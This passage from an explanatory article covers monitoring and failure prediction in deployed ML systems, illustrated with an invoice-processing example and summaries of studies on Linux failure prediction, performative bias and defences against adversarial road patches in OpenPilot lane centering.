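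They then refitted only the last layer of the monitor's network after every run, using the run's outcome. This raised the average post-switch AUROC to 0.656. It made no difference in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51. Retraining from scratch on the new task's runs, with the date of the switch known, gave 0.613.

These scores are still low, and the monitors were tested only on recordings. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the constantly updated monitor scored lower than the fixed one (0.56 against 0.62). The method also needs an outcome after every run, which the company doesn't have for invoices, and if a run is stopped, the company can't see how it would have ended. A company that knows when its vendors update their software can update the monitor mostly at those times.

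Jadhav and colleagues also found that adjusting the threshold automatically can make the monitor miss most failures. In one simulated test, adjusting it after every run to hold alarms at a target rate reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. When the threshold was adjusted only after successful runs, the only ones in which an alarm can be false, false alarms stayed at 8% and the monitor caught 94% of failures.

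### When conditions change

The invoices can change even if the software doesn't. The company may win customers in a new country, or a large supplier may redesign its invoices. The values of features that measure distance from the training data should then rise, and the share of invoices flagged may change. If audits also find more failures among unflagged invoices, the predictor needs attention.

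If the predictor still ranks the new invoices well, recalibrating it on recent cases may be enough. Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, tested a remedy of this kind on Linux computers. For each type of failure, their predictor used 8 to 15 measurements, such as memory use and disk activity, selected from 371 that monitoring software took every second. They trained it on a workload that mainly used the processor, then tested it on one that mainly used the disk and one that mainly used memory.

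For each new workload, only the normal range of each measurement and the alarm threshold were adjusted, using healthy runs of that workload. The predictor was not retrained, and its features stayed the same. The threshold was the score that healthy runs exceeded 0.5% of the time, and the alarm went off after five seconds above it.

| Workload | Failures caught | False alarms | Median warning | Type of failure identified correctly |
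|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 41 of 45 | 0.9% | 43 seconds | 14 of 41 |
| Memory | 47 of 50 | 0.92% | 83 seconds | 22 of 47 |

This is encouraging because a company can usually collect healthy runs long before it has enough failures. But the samples are small. Catching 41 of 45 failures is consistent with a true detection rate of about 79% to 97%, and the training data contained only 42 failures, three of them hangs. The researchers caused all the failures by injecting faults on a single type of machine. If they measured false alarms on the same healthy runs they used to set the threshold, the false alarm rate on new runs could be higher.

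On the new workloads, the predictor was much worse at identifying the type of failure than at detecting that one was coming. It correctly identified the type for 34% and 47% of the failures it detected, compared with all of them on the training workload. If the invoice company's alarm also suggests a cause, such as a poor scan, clerks should treat the suggestion with caution after any change in conditions, and automatic remedies that depend on the cause need to be tested again.

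Warning times also varied by type of failure. On the training workload, Dória and Campos measured how long before a failure the system became clearly unstable. The median was 215 seconds for processor failures but only 38 seconds for hangs, so an operator relying on an overall median could wrongly expect to have time to save work before a hang.

### When the alarm changes its own data

Clerks' corrections can bias a retrained predictor, a problem that *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls "performative bias". A typical sign is that the new version assigns lower risk to the invoices that clerks used to correct. The remedy is to train on the payments the system proposed, before clerks corrected them.

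The effect can also change over time, for example if clerks become busier and make fewer corrections. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) therefore suggests setting aside some cases at regular intervals to test whether the predictions are changing the outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) compares six monitoring procedures for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and reports that such procedures differ in their assumptions and in how quickly they detect a problem.

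### Shared faults and missing features

Some failures don't show up in any feature because every stage starts from the same wrong information. For example, a fault in the scanner's compression software might replace some 6s with 8s while keeping the digits sharp. The text reader would then report high confidence, and five extractors and a second vendor's reader would all return the same wrong number. The matcher would also return a high score if it allows small price differences.

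A shared source of error shows up as a cluster of failures among invoices with low predicted risk that share something, in this case the scanner. The remedy is a check that doesn't depend on that source, such as comparing the amount with an electronic statement from the supplier. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, similarly recommend redundant parts with different weaknesses, and use Bayesian networks to find causes that several parts share.

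In other cases the information is available, but nobody has turned it into a feature. For example, the predictor may have no feature that records the number format of the German invoice for 1.250 euros. Gansch and Adee use the term ontological uncertainty for cases like this, where a model leaves out something relevant altogether. Their example is a camera system that recognizes only cars and pedestrians. Training it on more pictures of cars and pedestrians would reduce its epistemic uncertainty, but it would still have no category for other objects.

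In their analysis of the camera, they give "unknown" objects a probability of 10%. The figure is a reminder to allow for surprises, but it is a guess and doesn't show which object is the surprise. They consider observing the system after release a better remedy than building more tolerance into it, because designers can only build in what they already know.

The invoice company can sort the failures found in audits by cause. If six of the 18 wrong payments involve German amounts, and the predictor rated all six at 1.8%, the predictor lacks a feature. The company can add one that records whether the amount would be read differently under German conventions. Until it has enough examples to retrain the predictor, it can send every invoice with such an amount to a clerk.

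An audit can miss rare causes of failure. If misread German amounts cause ten wrong payments in 10,000 invoices and the alarm flags none of them, an audit of 1,000 unflagged invoices would find about one on average, with a roughly 29% chance of finding none. The company should therefore also sort complaints by cause, even though complaints are a poor way to measure the overall failure rate.

A predictor can also mislabel a new type of failure as one it already knows. When Dória and Campos left one type of failure out of the training data at a time, the predictor identified none of the 42 failures correctly. That was inevitable if it could choose only from the types it knew. It labelled most processor failures as crashes and all the hangs as memory failures. Dória and Campos recommend treating new types as unclassified. Similarly, a company that shows clerks a suggested cause should include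 "none of these" as an option.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker can also cause failures deliberately, by choosing an input that makes the system fail and hides the signs of failure. The uncertainty features come from the same input as the answer, and often from the same network, so a change to the input can affect both. Someone who forges an invoice, for example, would naturally use a sharp scan, a familiar layout and the number of an open order, so the payment would look safe on every feature.

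An attack can also do harm by lowering confidence. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues studied OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Its perception stage detects the left and right lane lines and predicts a path. The planner averages the three, weighting each by perception's confidence scores.

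Earlier research showed that a patch on the road, designed to look like dirt, could steer the car out of its lane. Jiao and colleagues found that the patch bent the predicted path and lowered confidence in the lane lines, so the planner relied more on the bent path. The drop in confidence was a good sign of the attack, but the planner's response to it made the car's position worse.

Their defence passes perception's uncertainty on to planning and control. The system estimates the aleatoric uncertainty of each point on the lane lines with a second output from the network, and the epistemic uncertainty with 20 runs using dropout, then adds the two variances. When overall confidence falls below a threshold, it takes these steps:

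1. It looks back over the last 0.35 seconds and uses the perception result with the highest confidence.
2. It moves each lane line inwards by the estimated uncertainty, which leaves a narrower area that is probably safe.
3. It plans a path that depends more on the less uncertain of the two lines.
4. It slows the car down and steers according to the narrower lane.

Driving simulator tests covered 12 combinations of patch position and design at 20 metres a second. With the original software, the car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. The defence reduced the drift to between 0.1 and 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%. On recorded motorway images, where the drift with the original software exceeded 1.5 metres, the defence reduced the largest drift by about 67%.

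This is good evidence that later stages can limit the damage from an error they can't correct. It doesn't show how much of the improvement in the simulator came from the uncertainty estimates, because the defended car also slowed down. On the recorded images, where the researchers could not change the speed, the defence still worked well.

The defence is also untested against an attacker who knows about it. It starts only when confidence falls, so a patch that bent the path while keeping confidence high might never trigger it. The experiments covered only one type of attack.

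To catch forged invoices, the company needs at least one check that the sender can't influence. It can compare the bank account on the invoice with the one on file and, if they differ, phone the supplier on a number from its own records.
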